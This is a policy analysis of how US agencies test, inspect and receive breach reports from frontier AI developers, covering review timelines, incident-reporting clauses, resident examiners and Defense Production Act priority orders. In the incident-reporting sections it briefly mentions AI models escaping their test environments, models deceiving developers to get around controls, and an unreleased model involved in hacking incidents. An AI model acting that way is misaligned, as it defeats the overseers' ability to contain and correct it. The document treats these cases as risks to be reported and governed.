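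The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a federal store of model details and cyber-threat data could itself attract attackers. If a developer reaches SL4 at public expense and the government keeps a copy of the model at only SL2, spies will target the government's copy.

Executive Order 14409 makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure. Under the August framework, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opens them, according to Axios. Both are sensible, but the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer should get the protections written into its own contract. The contract needs at least this much:

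- The government keeps any copy at a security level no lower than the developer's own.
- It uses the copy only for testing, and deletes it within a fixed time, say ten days after the tests end.
- It gives the developer the access logs, and reports any breach within 72 hours.

The limit on use matters because a model with its safeguards off is a useful hacking tool, and the agencies best able to test it also have the most use for such a tool. The government should buy the model if it wants to use it for operations.

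Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but it isn't clear whose employees. Nolan reads the phrase as a limit on the developer's own staff, which would burden the developer far more than a limit on civil servants. The Nolan article also gives a reason for such a limit, since an unreleased OpenAI model had some part in the company's recent hacking incidents. An agreement could address that danger more narrowly, for example by barring staff from running the model as an unsupervised agent with internet access until testing ends.

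### How long testing lasts

The administration's rejected May draft of the order allowed reviews of up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed order allows "up to 30 days". The review comes before the model goes to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks with selected partners in the summer of 2026 before its general release. If a full 30-day review had come first, the public would have waited about 44 days.

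As De Mooy notes, outsiders don't know when the 30-day period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when it ends. The start is the easiest to get wrong. The period should start when testers can first run a working version of the model. If it starts when the developer announces that the model is ready, the developer can take two weeks to set up access and leave testers with about half the time.

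Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to the final version as possible. The test results then apply to the model people will use, but the developer has little time to fix any serious problems testers find. An earlier version leaves more time but may behave differently from the finished one. Under an agreement, the developer could submit an early version for rough testing, then give the government perhaps ten days with the final version to check what has changed.

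### Who sees the results

The developer should see the government's test findings first, because it is the only party that can fix the model. Under Executive Order 14409, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which allows them to share nothing. A security-support agreement should promise the developer a written summary of every serious finding, even if the government keeps its testing method secret.

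Test results are shared widely within government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies may face probing questions about how they designed and trained a model. A developer may therefore worry that what it tells a tester will reach an official who is deciding on a contract or an export rule. A practical safeguard is to name the agencies that may receive results and to require the developer's consent for any use outside national security. Keeping the findings from every official who makes such decisions would be unrealistic, and arguably wrong if a finding is alarming. Since CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House, the list of agencies should specify whether the White House may receive results.

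The public learns very little about these reviews. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. She proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, along with prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Taxpayers who are paying for a developer's security have a fair claim to this information, and publishing it would not help spies.

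### Who gets the model first

Early access to a frontier model is valuable because it lets organizations find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do and gives them a head start on competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner program as highly sought after in corporate America, and its rules as a mystery to people outside the administration.

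Developers used to choose their early users themselves. Anthropic had picked cybersecurity partners for an earlier release of Mythos through its Project Glasswing program, and OpenAI had a similar group, Daybreak. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC reported in July 2026 that a new government program, Gold Eagle, would decide which partners got new models. By then, after a shutdown, the commerce secretary had restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organizations. The administration did not reveal how it would vet them or on what grounds, according to the German broadcaster DW.

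Choosing organizations in secret invites favoritism, or at least the suspicion of it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. A power company, for instance, might qualify because many people depend on its systems. Some cases would still be hard to decide, but a rejected applicant could at least argue that it met the criteria.

Officials can test a model without choosing its customers, so a testing condition doesn't need to give them that power, and a developer will resist giving it up. If the government insists on a role, the developer could still draw up the list of customers. The agreement could then let the government object to a proposed customer within five working days, on a written security ground such as foreign control.

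### What happens after a bad result

Executive Order 14409 sets no formal consequence for a bad result. The developer might learn of the problem, but it is free to release the model anyway.

Critics say that practice has been very different, a case Adam Conner makes at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw both from the public. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days, though Quartz described Fable 5 as still restricted in July. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that after what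 happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional.

People other than the administration's usual opponents share this complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was written by someone who predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would become involuntary licensing, and who later took the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as confirmation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also called it a "de facto licensing regime". A former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approval.

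A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, telling reporters that companies deal with it voluntarily and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz. The order's text supports the official's account. The Anthropic shutdown was based on export control law, which existed long before the order, and Conner himself accepts that the shutdown may have been legitimate.

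Still, the denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. A company that has just watched a rival lose its main products for weeks will probably agree to a "request", whatever the order's text allows. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for how officials treated those two developers that month, but it is much less certain that the name fits what came later. Fortune (2026) reported that Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and did not mention a forced delay. The framework that has governed reviews since August is secret.

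An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme not authorized by statute. But courts can act only after someone sues. A developer that agreed to a delay has little to challenge, and one that relies on the government for threat warnings has a further reason not to sue. Security support could make developers even more reluctant, because officials could withdraw that too.

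The opposite complaint is that this kind of testing is too weak. Khan (2026) makes this complaint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, about a different scheme that OpenAI proposed to Congress on June 2. OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan thinks that disclosing the findings and holding the developer liable would be enough for most harms, but that neither would undo a catastrophe. On June 10, Anthropic published a stricter proposal, modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models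 that failed testing.

Both complaints can be right, because officials in June had a lot of power over releases and no published rules for using it, while OpenAI's plan has fairly clear rules but gives officials little power. De Mooy's proposal would fix the lack of rules. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons, could appeal to another part of government, and could release the model if the time for review ran out.

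Khan and De Mooy disagree about that last point, since Khan would prefer a limited extension over automatic release. The better rule depends on who caused the delay. If the developer was slow to provide access, the testers should get the lost days back. If the testers were short of staff, an extension makes the developer wait because the government planned poorly, and gives the government less reason to hire. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and that skilled staff and classified computers cost more than running the tests. A government that can subsidize those companies' security can presumably afford enough testers.

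A support agreement could realistically let the government delay a model's release once, but it shouldn't let the government block the release. A power to block would deter developers, and a decision that serious needs a law that applies to every company, including those that don't want help. The delay clause might read: "If testing shows that the model gives substantial help with a listed harm, the agency may delay release once, by up to 30 days, with written reasons." The list of harms, which sets what a model must be safe against, would be negotiated separately. After the delay, the developer could release the model unless another law forbade it.

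### What a delay costs

METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 110 days. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The best public models could then complete tasks of about 27 hours. At the estimated rate, the length of task the best models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over a wait of *d* days.

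| Wait | Growth of the frontier | A 27-hour frontier becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (what some in industry wanted) | 9% | 29 hours |
| 30 days (the order) | 21% | 33 hours |
| 44 days (the order plus two weeks with partners) | 32% | 36 hours |
| 90 days (the May draft) | 76% | 48 hours |

If every developer waits 30 days before every release, the public always has models that are 30 days older than they would have been. On any given date, the longest tasks those models can handle are about 17% shorter (1 divided by 1.21, because task length grows 21% in 30 days). Reviews don't slow the rate of improvement, because developers keep working during the wait, so the lag stays at 30 days however many reviews there are.

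That changes if the developer's own staff can't use the model. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days and needs each one to build the next. If a review freezes that work for 30 days, each cycle takes 150 days, and the doubling time rises from 110 days to about 138. After a year, the frontier has grown about sixfold instead of tenfold. This is a worst case, since plenty of research doesn't depend on the newest model. But it suggests the reported limit on employee access, if it applies to developers, could delay progress by far more than 30 days.

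Foreign competition also makes delaying a release more harmful. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model close to the best American ones, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." If a Chinese rival is 120 days behind, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of the American developer's lead in the market. The developer would still have the better model, though, so it would mainly lose customers.

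These costs must be weighed against the chance of preventing something terrible. If a day's delay cost the developer and its users a combined $20 million, a 30-day review would cost $600 million. If a dangerous release would do $60 billion of damage, such reviews would break even if one in every hundred prevented a dangerous release. Nobody knows the real figures. But a review can only prevent damage if somebody acts on the result, so a long wait is hard to justify when officials may not tell the developer what they found.

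Government testers can also shorten the wait by working while developers run their own pre-release safety tests. If the developer's tests take 20 days and both sides start together, a 30-day review adds only ten days, during which the frontier moves by about 7%.

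## Sharing information, reporting breaches and admitting inspectors

Testing a model shows officials how much damage a thief could do with it, but not whether the developer can prevent the theft. A government that has paid for security needs other ways to find that out. The developer can report breaches and admit inspectors, and the two sides can regularly share what they know about attackers.

Companies in older industries have had such duties for decades. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security schemes, including those for defense contractors, chemical plants and nuclear power plants. Too little data on security performance is public for them to tell which scheme gives the best security, but they identified where schemes had failed. Anyone drafting terms for AI developers can learn a lot from those failures.

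### What the developer has to report

The obvious precedent for a breach-reporting condition is DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause that the Defense Department puts into contracts involving sensitive defense information. Contractors must report any "cyber incident" within 72 hours of discovering it. The term covers anything done through computer networks that compromises or might harm a system or its information, so it does not clearly include an employee walking out with model weights on a disk.

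The state AI laws leave a bigger gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and notes that all three deal with incident reporting. But SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the best model in the country and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not oblige the developer to tell California. The same is probably true in New York, which borrowed heavily from California's text when it amended its act. The drafters of these laws were thinking more about catastrophes than espionage, so a support agreement can't rely on the laws to ensure that a theft is reported.

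The agreement therefore needs its own list of events to report, and the hard part is deciding which events to leave out. Large companies face constant attempted break-ins, and if a developer has to report every one, officials will stop reading the reports. The Department of Health and Human Services, which investigates breaches of medical records, is an example of an overloaded agency. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

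Nuclear regulators deal with this by sorting events. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cyber rule, a power plant has one hour to report an attack that has harmed its safety or security functions. It has four hours if the attack could have done so or came from somebody with access, and eight hours for signs that someone is gathering intelligence on the plant. A version for AI developers could work like this:

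- **By telephone within four hours:** someone has copied any part of the weights, or a model is running outside the developer's control.
- **In writing within 72 hours:** either of the above, an insider who opened the weights without permission, an intruder who reached a system that holds them, or a model that crossed the boundary of its test environment and was stopped.
- **In a quarterly tally:** attempts that failed at the outer defenses.

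The words "any part" matter because a thief may take the file in pieces over time. The insider entry should apply even if nothing was taken, since a spy may well look around before copying anything.

Models have already left their test environments. Anthropic revealed a hacking incident that CBS News described in September 2026 as the fourth of its kind. The same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. People can argue for weeks about whether an incident meets that standard. A support agreement could instead base reporting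 on whether the model reached a system that its operators had not approved, which engineers can usually determine from the logs.

### When the clock starts

DFARS 7012 starts its clock at discovery, which sounds precise but leaves a developer room to delay. A security team may see strange traffic on the first of the month, investigate for ten days, and decide on the eleventh that it has "discovered" a theft. Its report on the fourteenth is then on time. A better trigger is suspicion with some basis:

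"Once any member of its security staff has reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable event has occurred, the developer must telephone the named desk within four hours and report in writing within 72 hours."

Four hours is a short deadline for reporting a breach, but a prompt report can sometimes help stop a thief from getting the whole model. If a limiter on outgoing data stretches the theft over eleven days, a developer that notices on the second day has lost less than a fifth of the file, and the agencies may still be able to identify who is receiving it.

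A developer with four hours to report a breach by phone will get some things wrong. The call should only have to cover which model is affected, whether the copying is still going on, and whom to call back. The agreement should also let the developer correct its first account without penalty, because otherwise its lawyers will delay the call until they have checked every word.

Late discovery is harder to fix. A reporting period that starts at discovery, or even at suspicion, favors developers that don't look for breaches. If an intruder gets in during January and nobody notices until June, a report in June meets the deadline but is nearly useless. The agreement can require monitoring, such as an alarm on any copying of weights and a year of access logs. It can also start the reporting period when working alarms would have given the developer reasonable grounds for suspicion. A developer that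 missed a breach because it let its monitoring lapse would then be reporting late.

### Who hears about it, and what evidence survives

The agreement should name one government desk that developers can reach at any hour to report a theft, so that they don't have to work out which agency to call. That desk should be responsible for telling the rest of government. The Congressional Research Service notes that the NSA is to do its share of the NSPM-11 work through its AI Security Center, which makes that center a natural choice. But the NSA also decides which models are covered for testing, and a developer may not want to report a breach to the same agency. The FBI would be a reasonable alternative.

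The evidence rules in DFARS 7012 are worth copying with changes. A contractor must keep images of the affected systems, meaning exact copies of their disks, along with relevant network records, for at least 90 days after it reports. It must also hand over any malware it finds and, if asked, give the department access to further information or equipment for forensic analysis. A developer with tens of thousands of servers can't copy them all, so an AI agreement should require it to keep the access logs for the weights, records of outgoing traffic, images of every machine that held or accessed the stolen files and, if an AI agent was involved, the record of what it did. Ninety days seems short for a state operation that may have started months before anyone noticed. A year would be safer, and these companies can easily afford the storage.

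Developers most often lose evidence by cleaning up after a breach, because engineers who find an intruder want to wipe the machines and start again. The agreement should require them to copy the machines first, unless the delay would let the theft continue.

### Weights copied on a Friday night

A hypothetical developer has listed shares, a defense contract, customers in Europe and a support agreement on the terms above. At 10 p.m. on Friday, February 5, 2027, its security staff find that someone has copied the weights of a frontier model to a rented server abroad.

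Two more deadlines apply to a company like this. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights. US securities rules give a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident publicly after deciding that it is material to investors. In the table, the company makes that decision on Monday.

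| Duty | Clock starts | Clock ends | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agreement, call | Friday, 10 p.m. | Saturday, 2 a.m. | The named desk: which model, whether copying continues, whom to ring |
| Support agreement, written report | Friday, 10 p.m. | Monday, February 8, 10 p.m. | The same desk: how the thief got in, what left, what evidence exists |
| DFARS 7012 | Friday, 10 p.m., if defense information or its systems are affected | Monday, February 8, 10 p.m. | Defense Department: affected systems and contracts, any malware |
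| RAISE Act | Only if the theft counts as a critical safety incident | Monday, February 8, 10 p.m., at the earliest | New York officials: a description of the incident |
| EU code of practice | Friday, 10 p.m., if the code covers the model | Wednesday, February 10 | The European Commission's AI Office: a first account |
| US securities rules | Monday, February 8 | Friday, February 12 | Everybody, including the thief |
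| SB 53 | Only if someone has been hurt | Saturday, February 20, at the earliest | California's Office of Emergency Services: a description of the incident |

The developer's lawyers would have to check the Illinois act the same weekend.

Without the support agreement, it's quite possible that the developer wouldn't have to tell any American security agency about this theft before the public found out. The defense clause may not apply, and the two state reporting deadlines would probably never be triggered. The developer might first have to notify the European Union, and then stock-market investors.

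The public filing can also alert the thief, by the following Friday, that the developer knows about the theft, perhaps while agents are still watching the foreign server. The securities rules let a company delay the filing, at first for up to 30 days, if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company can't arrange that alone in four days, so the agreement should require the named desk to take a request for delay to the Justice Department within one business day.

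The requirement to preserve evidence lasts the longest. If the developer sends its defense report on Sunday, February 7, it must keep the disk images until at least May 8.

### Who inspects

Reports depend on the developer being honest and attentive, and companies have a poor record of vouching for themselves. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), mismanaged unpatched vulnerabilities, and protected sensitive files badly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. The health department also relied on self-assessment, and when it began to audit on its own initiative, it found widespread noncompliance. Frontier developers may do better because they have far better security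 staff than a small parts supplier or a rural clinic, but their reports would still need checking.

The assessors can be officials or private firms, and Congress and the states are leaning toward private firms. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that each very large developer would have to retain a verifier for ongoing assessment. Below that tier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit, and anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have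 to file incident reports.

Private assessors usually have a conflict of interest, because the company they examine pays them. Their quality also varies. Independent researchers found that some scanning tools used to certify security in the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious holes got certificates anyway. ARI's (2026) framework for frontier AI would start with government examiners and bring in accredited private ones only once there is a robust market of firms that can resist capture by the companies they check.

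Government inspection has usually failed for a different reason, a shortage of inspectors. The health department oversees more than a million organizations. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved services. But there are only about five frontier developers, and a team of thirty could know all of them well. Official inspectors can also read the classified reports on how foreign intelligence services break in, which they need to judge whether a site would hold at SL4 or SL5. Officials are therefore the better choice for inspecting subsidized security, with help from the federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as model assessors. For ordinary controls, the agreement can accept a private audit, such as the one Illinois requires, to avoid duplicate inspections.

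### Notice, copying and failure

Existing schemes differ on whether inspectors should give notice. Inspectors for the National Industrial Security Program, which covers contractors that hold classified information, normally give notice but may arrive without it. Chemical-plant inspectors usually gave 24 hours' notice. The rules are strictest for nuclear plants, where staff must not even warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

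Giving notice of an inspection saves everyone time when inspectors want to read documents and interview engineers, but it makes checks on daily habits unreliable, such as whether people share passwords or prop doors open. An agreement could allow one announced review a year and a few surprise visits limited to practices that a company can change overnight.

A few inspections a year can easily miss a temporary security lapse. If a lapse lasts 60 days and inspectors arrive at *n* random times a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within the lapse is 1 − (1 − 60/365)ⁿ. That is about 30% with two visits and 66% with six, even if inspectors notice every lapse present when they visit. Automatic monitoring works better for anything a machine can measure, such as how many accounts can access the model weights.

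Inspectors also need definite standards to inspect against. The industrial security rules are prescriptive, and one security manager told the RAND team that this made them easier to understand and follow. Others found such rules too rigid, and one expert said they encourage box-ticking. The chemical scheme instead set 18 performance standards and let each plant choose how to meet them, in a plan that officials reviewed. That gave plants useful freedom, but the department then did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. AI developers probably need fixed rules for who may access the weights and, for everything else, a performance test in which a red team attacks. The parties should revise both every year.

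What inspectors may carry away will be the most sensitive term for the developer. The agreement can let them see everything relevant to security but copy much less:

"Inspectors may copy access logs, system settings and their own interview notes, but not model weights, training code or research results. Before the inspectors leave, the developer shall receive a list of every item they copied."

When a developer fails an inspection, it should first get a chance to fix the faults. In several schemes RAND studied, auditors also advise companies on closing gaps, which suits a program meant to protect the model. The developer should receive a written list of faults, with a deadline for fixing each, and then a second inspection. Penalties depend on the legal form of the support and should apply only to a developer that ignores the list or lies about it.

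Incident reports can help governments decide where to send inspectors next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission targets its inspections at plants with recurring or high-impact events. Under a similar system, a developer may become reluctant to report incidents honestly if it expects each report to bring more inspectors. The agreement could limit a visit that follows a report to the systems involved in the incident.

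The chemical scheme lapsed in 2023 when Congress did not renew it. Information-sharing, reporting and inspection terms written into a contract would not depend on such a renewal, although they would last only as long as the contract.

### Examiners who stay

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a congressional paper from November, proposes embedding teams of federal examiners at the companies that build the most advanced models. The paper doesn't carry the name of any member or office, so it is unclear how many members would vote for the proposal.

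Under this plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and publish it within six months. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models. While a model was being built, they would check that its safeguards matched its hazard level and protected it from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper's precedents are federal supervision of big banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

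Nuclear power provides the most concrete precedent for admitting inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant, with their own office there, and moves them after a maximum of seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. They mostly monitor safety, though, and visiting specialists check security. Resident inspectors could be useful at frontier AI developers because these companies change their systems from week to week, and the findings of an annual inspection would soon be out of date.

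Inspectors need more than access. Silicon Valley Bank had a dedicated team of federal supervisors, but 31 of their findings were still open when it collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review faulted the supervisors for not making the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Inspectors who have full access to an AI developer but can't require changes might also fail to get problems fixed in time.

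They would also be a security risk. A foreign service that can't recruit an engineer might try an examiner, who has full access and a civil servant's salary. And the line around business decisions looks hard to hold, because whether to move a model to a safer but slower system is a security question and a business decision at once. (It may also affect whether the law treats the developer as part of the state, a separate problem.)

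If a support agreement includes resident examiners, they should have access to rooms, logs and people, but no personal login to the weights. They should undergo the same vetting as the developer's most trusted staff and be barred from working for any frontier developer for perhaps two years after their posting ends. They should be able to demand a written answer from a named executive within a week, and to refer unanswered demands to the agency's head. A developer might accept these terms if its subsidized site held SL5 models. For a company at SL3, visits from inspectors are enough.

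### What each side tells the other

A developer that reports breaches and admits inspectors will want threat intelligence from the government in return. A clause that only promises to "share threat information" would probably produce more of the unusable warnings that companies already complain about. The agreement should specify what the government will provide, such as an assessment twice a year of which foreign intelligence services are targeting the developer, and a warning within 24 hours when an agency learns of a planned or current attack.

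The government should also have a duty to report breaches to developers. Agencies may learn of a model's theft from a source abroad before the developer does. They will sometimes have good reason to delay telling the developer, because a sudden change in its defenses could expose the source. But the developer is losing its most valuable property in the meantime. A fair rule would require agencies to notify the developer within 72 hours unless a senior official decides in writing to wait, and would require that official to review the decision every two weeks.

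In return, the developer can share technical traces of attacks, the accounts it suspects of distilling its models, and reports that it searched for a threat and found nothing. Traces of distillation are most useful when several developers pool them, since one customer may spread its questions across several developers' models. Sharing customer data between competitors raises antitrust concerns, which is one reason developers want legal protection for it.

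### Protecting what the developer shares

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides that protection for ordinary hacking data. It shields companies that share technical signs of an attack from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing, exempts the data from freedom-of-information requests, and mostly stops regulators from using it against the company that sent it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that long-term renewal of the act was still held up in June 2026, so a developer shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Congress also wrote the act for cyber threats, so its definitions may not cover a report that a model got out of its test environment or a list of customers who ask suspiciously many questions.

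An agreement can fill only part of the gap. The agency can promise to treat incident reports as confidential business information, which the freedom-of-information law lets it withhold, and to warn the developer before releasing anything. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the secrecy around the White House's testing framework has already led to one lawsuit over a freedom-of-information request. Incident reports would interest the same people even more, so the agency will need to be ready to keep its promises.

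The agency can also bind itself not to punish honesty. The defense purchasing rules have a sentence worth copying, under which a reported incident is not by itself evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security. The AI version might read:

"The agency shall not treat a report as evidence of a breach of this agreement, or reduce its support because of the report, unless the developer knowingly concealed or falsified a material fact."

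This matters more for AI developers than for most contractors. The government forced Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, and a developer that reports a runaway model may fear the same treatment. It may also fear losing the threat warnings just when it needs them. No clause will remove these fears entirely, so the agreement should also protect employees who report a hidden breach directly to the named desk.

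A contract binds only those who sign it, so it can't stop a customer from suing or a state attorney general from investigating. Only a statute could keep a report out of court. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and then seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

How far such a statute should go is disputed. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that complying with a federal scheme should not bring immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. That seems right, and it is compatible with protecting the breach report. If a developer left its weights on an open server, a plaintiff should be able to prove it from the developer's own records, but not from its report to the government, since that would discourage developers from reporting. Protecting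 the records as well would let careless developers escape liability.

California is still working out how to implement SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Keeping the government's files small

Each of these duties creates records that a foreign intelligence service would want. A few years of incident reports and inspection findings from five developers would show how to steal from them. Executive Order 14409 already calls for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, to gather information on AI-related weaknesses and threats. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget, which is a concern for anyone whose secrets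 might be held there. Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) also aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents, so there may soon be more than one such collection.

The best way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. Detailed findings can stay on a machine at the developer's site, where inspectors come to read them, while the agency's own files record only that a fault exists, how serious it is and when the developer must fix it. The clearinghouse can receive the attacker's methods without the victim's name or network plans. The agency should delete whatever it does keep once the fault is fixed and any legal duty to hold the record has ended.

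Agencies can recognize stolen weights without holding a copy themselves. The developer can give them a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters computed from its contents that nobody can turn back into the file. If agents find a suspicious file on a foreign server, they can compute its hash and compare it with the developer's. This will catch only careless thieves, because changing a single number in the file changes its hash, but the hashes the government stores would not be worth stealing.

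## Giving the government priority on compute and models

In a war or a large cyberattack, a government that has helped protect a frontier model may want to use it quickly. The developer will probably be using its chips to serve customers and train its next model. American officials can get priority in two ways. They can use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders ahead of all others, whether or not the supplier has received government help. Or they can negotiate a priority clause in the support agreement, in which the developer promises some of its capacity in advance. How useful that clause is depends on what the Act already allows.

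### How a rated order works

Title I of the Act lets the president make a supplier accept a defense order and fill it before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that officials regularly use the Act to have their orders filled first, including orders for software. They have barely used allocation since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminum and copper. However, both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

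A rated order is a purchase order that uses the first power. Under the Commerce Department's regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, it needs a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is for national defense. The rating is either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders as well. The Pentagon's leaders reserve DX for a short list of top-priority programs.

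A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, though in some emergencies it may have only hours. Suppose a cloud company receives a DO order for 5,000 chips from June 1. If ordinary customers have booked those chips, the company must reschedule those customers. If the chips are committed to an earlier DO order until June 20, the company must reject the June 1 date and offer June 20 instead.

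A supplier may refuse a rated order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment. It may also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override these refusals. A contractor that accepts a rated order must generally pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so an AI developer could receive a rated order from an aerospace company.

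A supplier can charge for a rated order, but no more than it would for a comparable unrated one. The Act doesn't compensate the supplier for business it loses by putting other customers second, but section 707 protects it from those customers' claims if the delay results from complying with an order under the Act. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this section gives immunity but doesn't oblige the government to reimburse a supplier that ends up paying a claim anyway. Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but the risk of prison would matter to its executives.

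The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he also finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting the defense need any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Section 101(b) requires this finding only for controls on the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a condition on any use of Title I. An order dividing the country's AI chips between the military and everyone else would need the finding, but one priority order to one developer probably wouldn't.

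### In force until December 11

As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but it expires on December 11. The latest renewal, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), is one sentence that replaces the old expiry date of September 30 and changes nothing about AI. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law that contains it on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. His administration has kept using the Act. On October 8 it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which covers financial help to industry, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reported.

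Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times and let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A few provisions never expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the protection from customers' claims among them, so a supplier still filling an order when the Act lapsed should keep that protection.

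A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031, and the Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit may be weaker than it looks, because presidents have kept dozens of national emergencies in force at once, including one over Iran from 1979. The bill mentions AI only as one of six fields for a new subcommittee to consider.

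### Chips, weights and information

The Act works well for cloud computing, because a company that rents out chips is selling a service, and officials can put their job ahead of other customers' jobs. A developer's own training cluster is harder to reach. If the developer has never rented out those chips, it can refuse a rated order because they are for its own use. If it has rented some out, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold in the past two years. It is unclear whether selling a model's answers counts as selling the computing power behind them.

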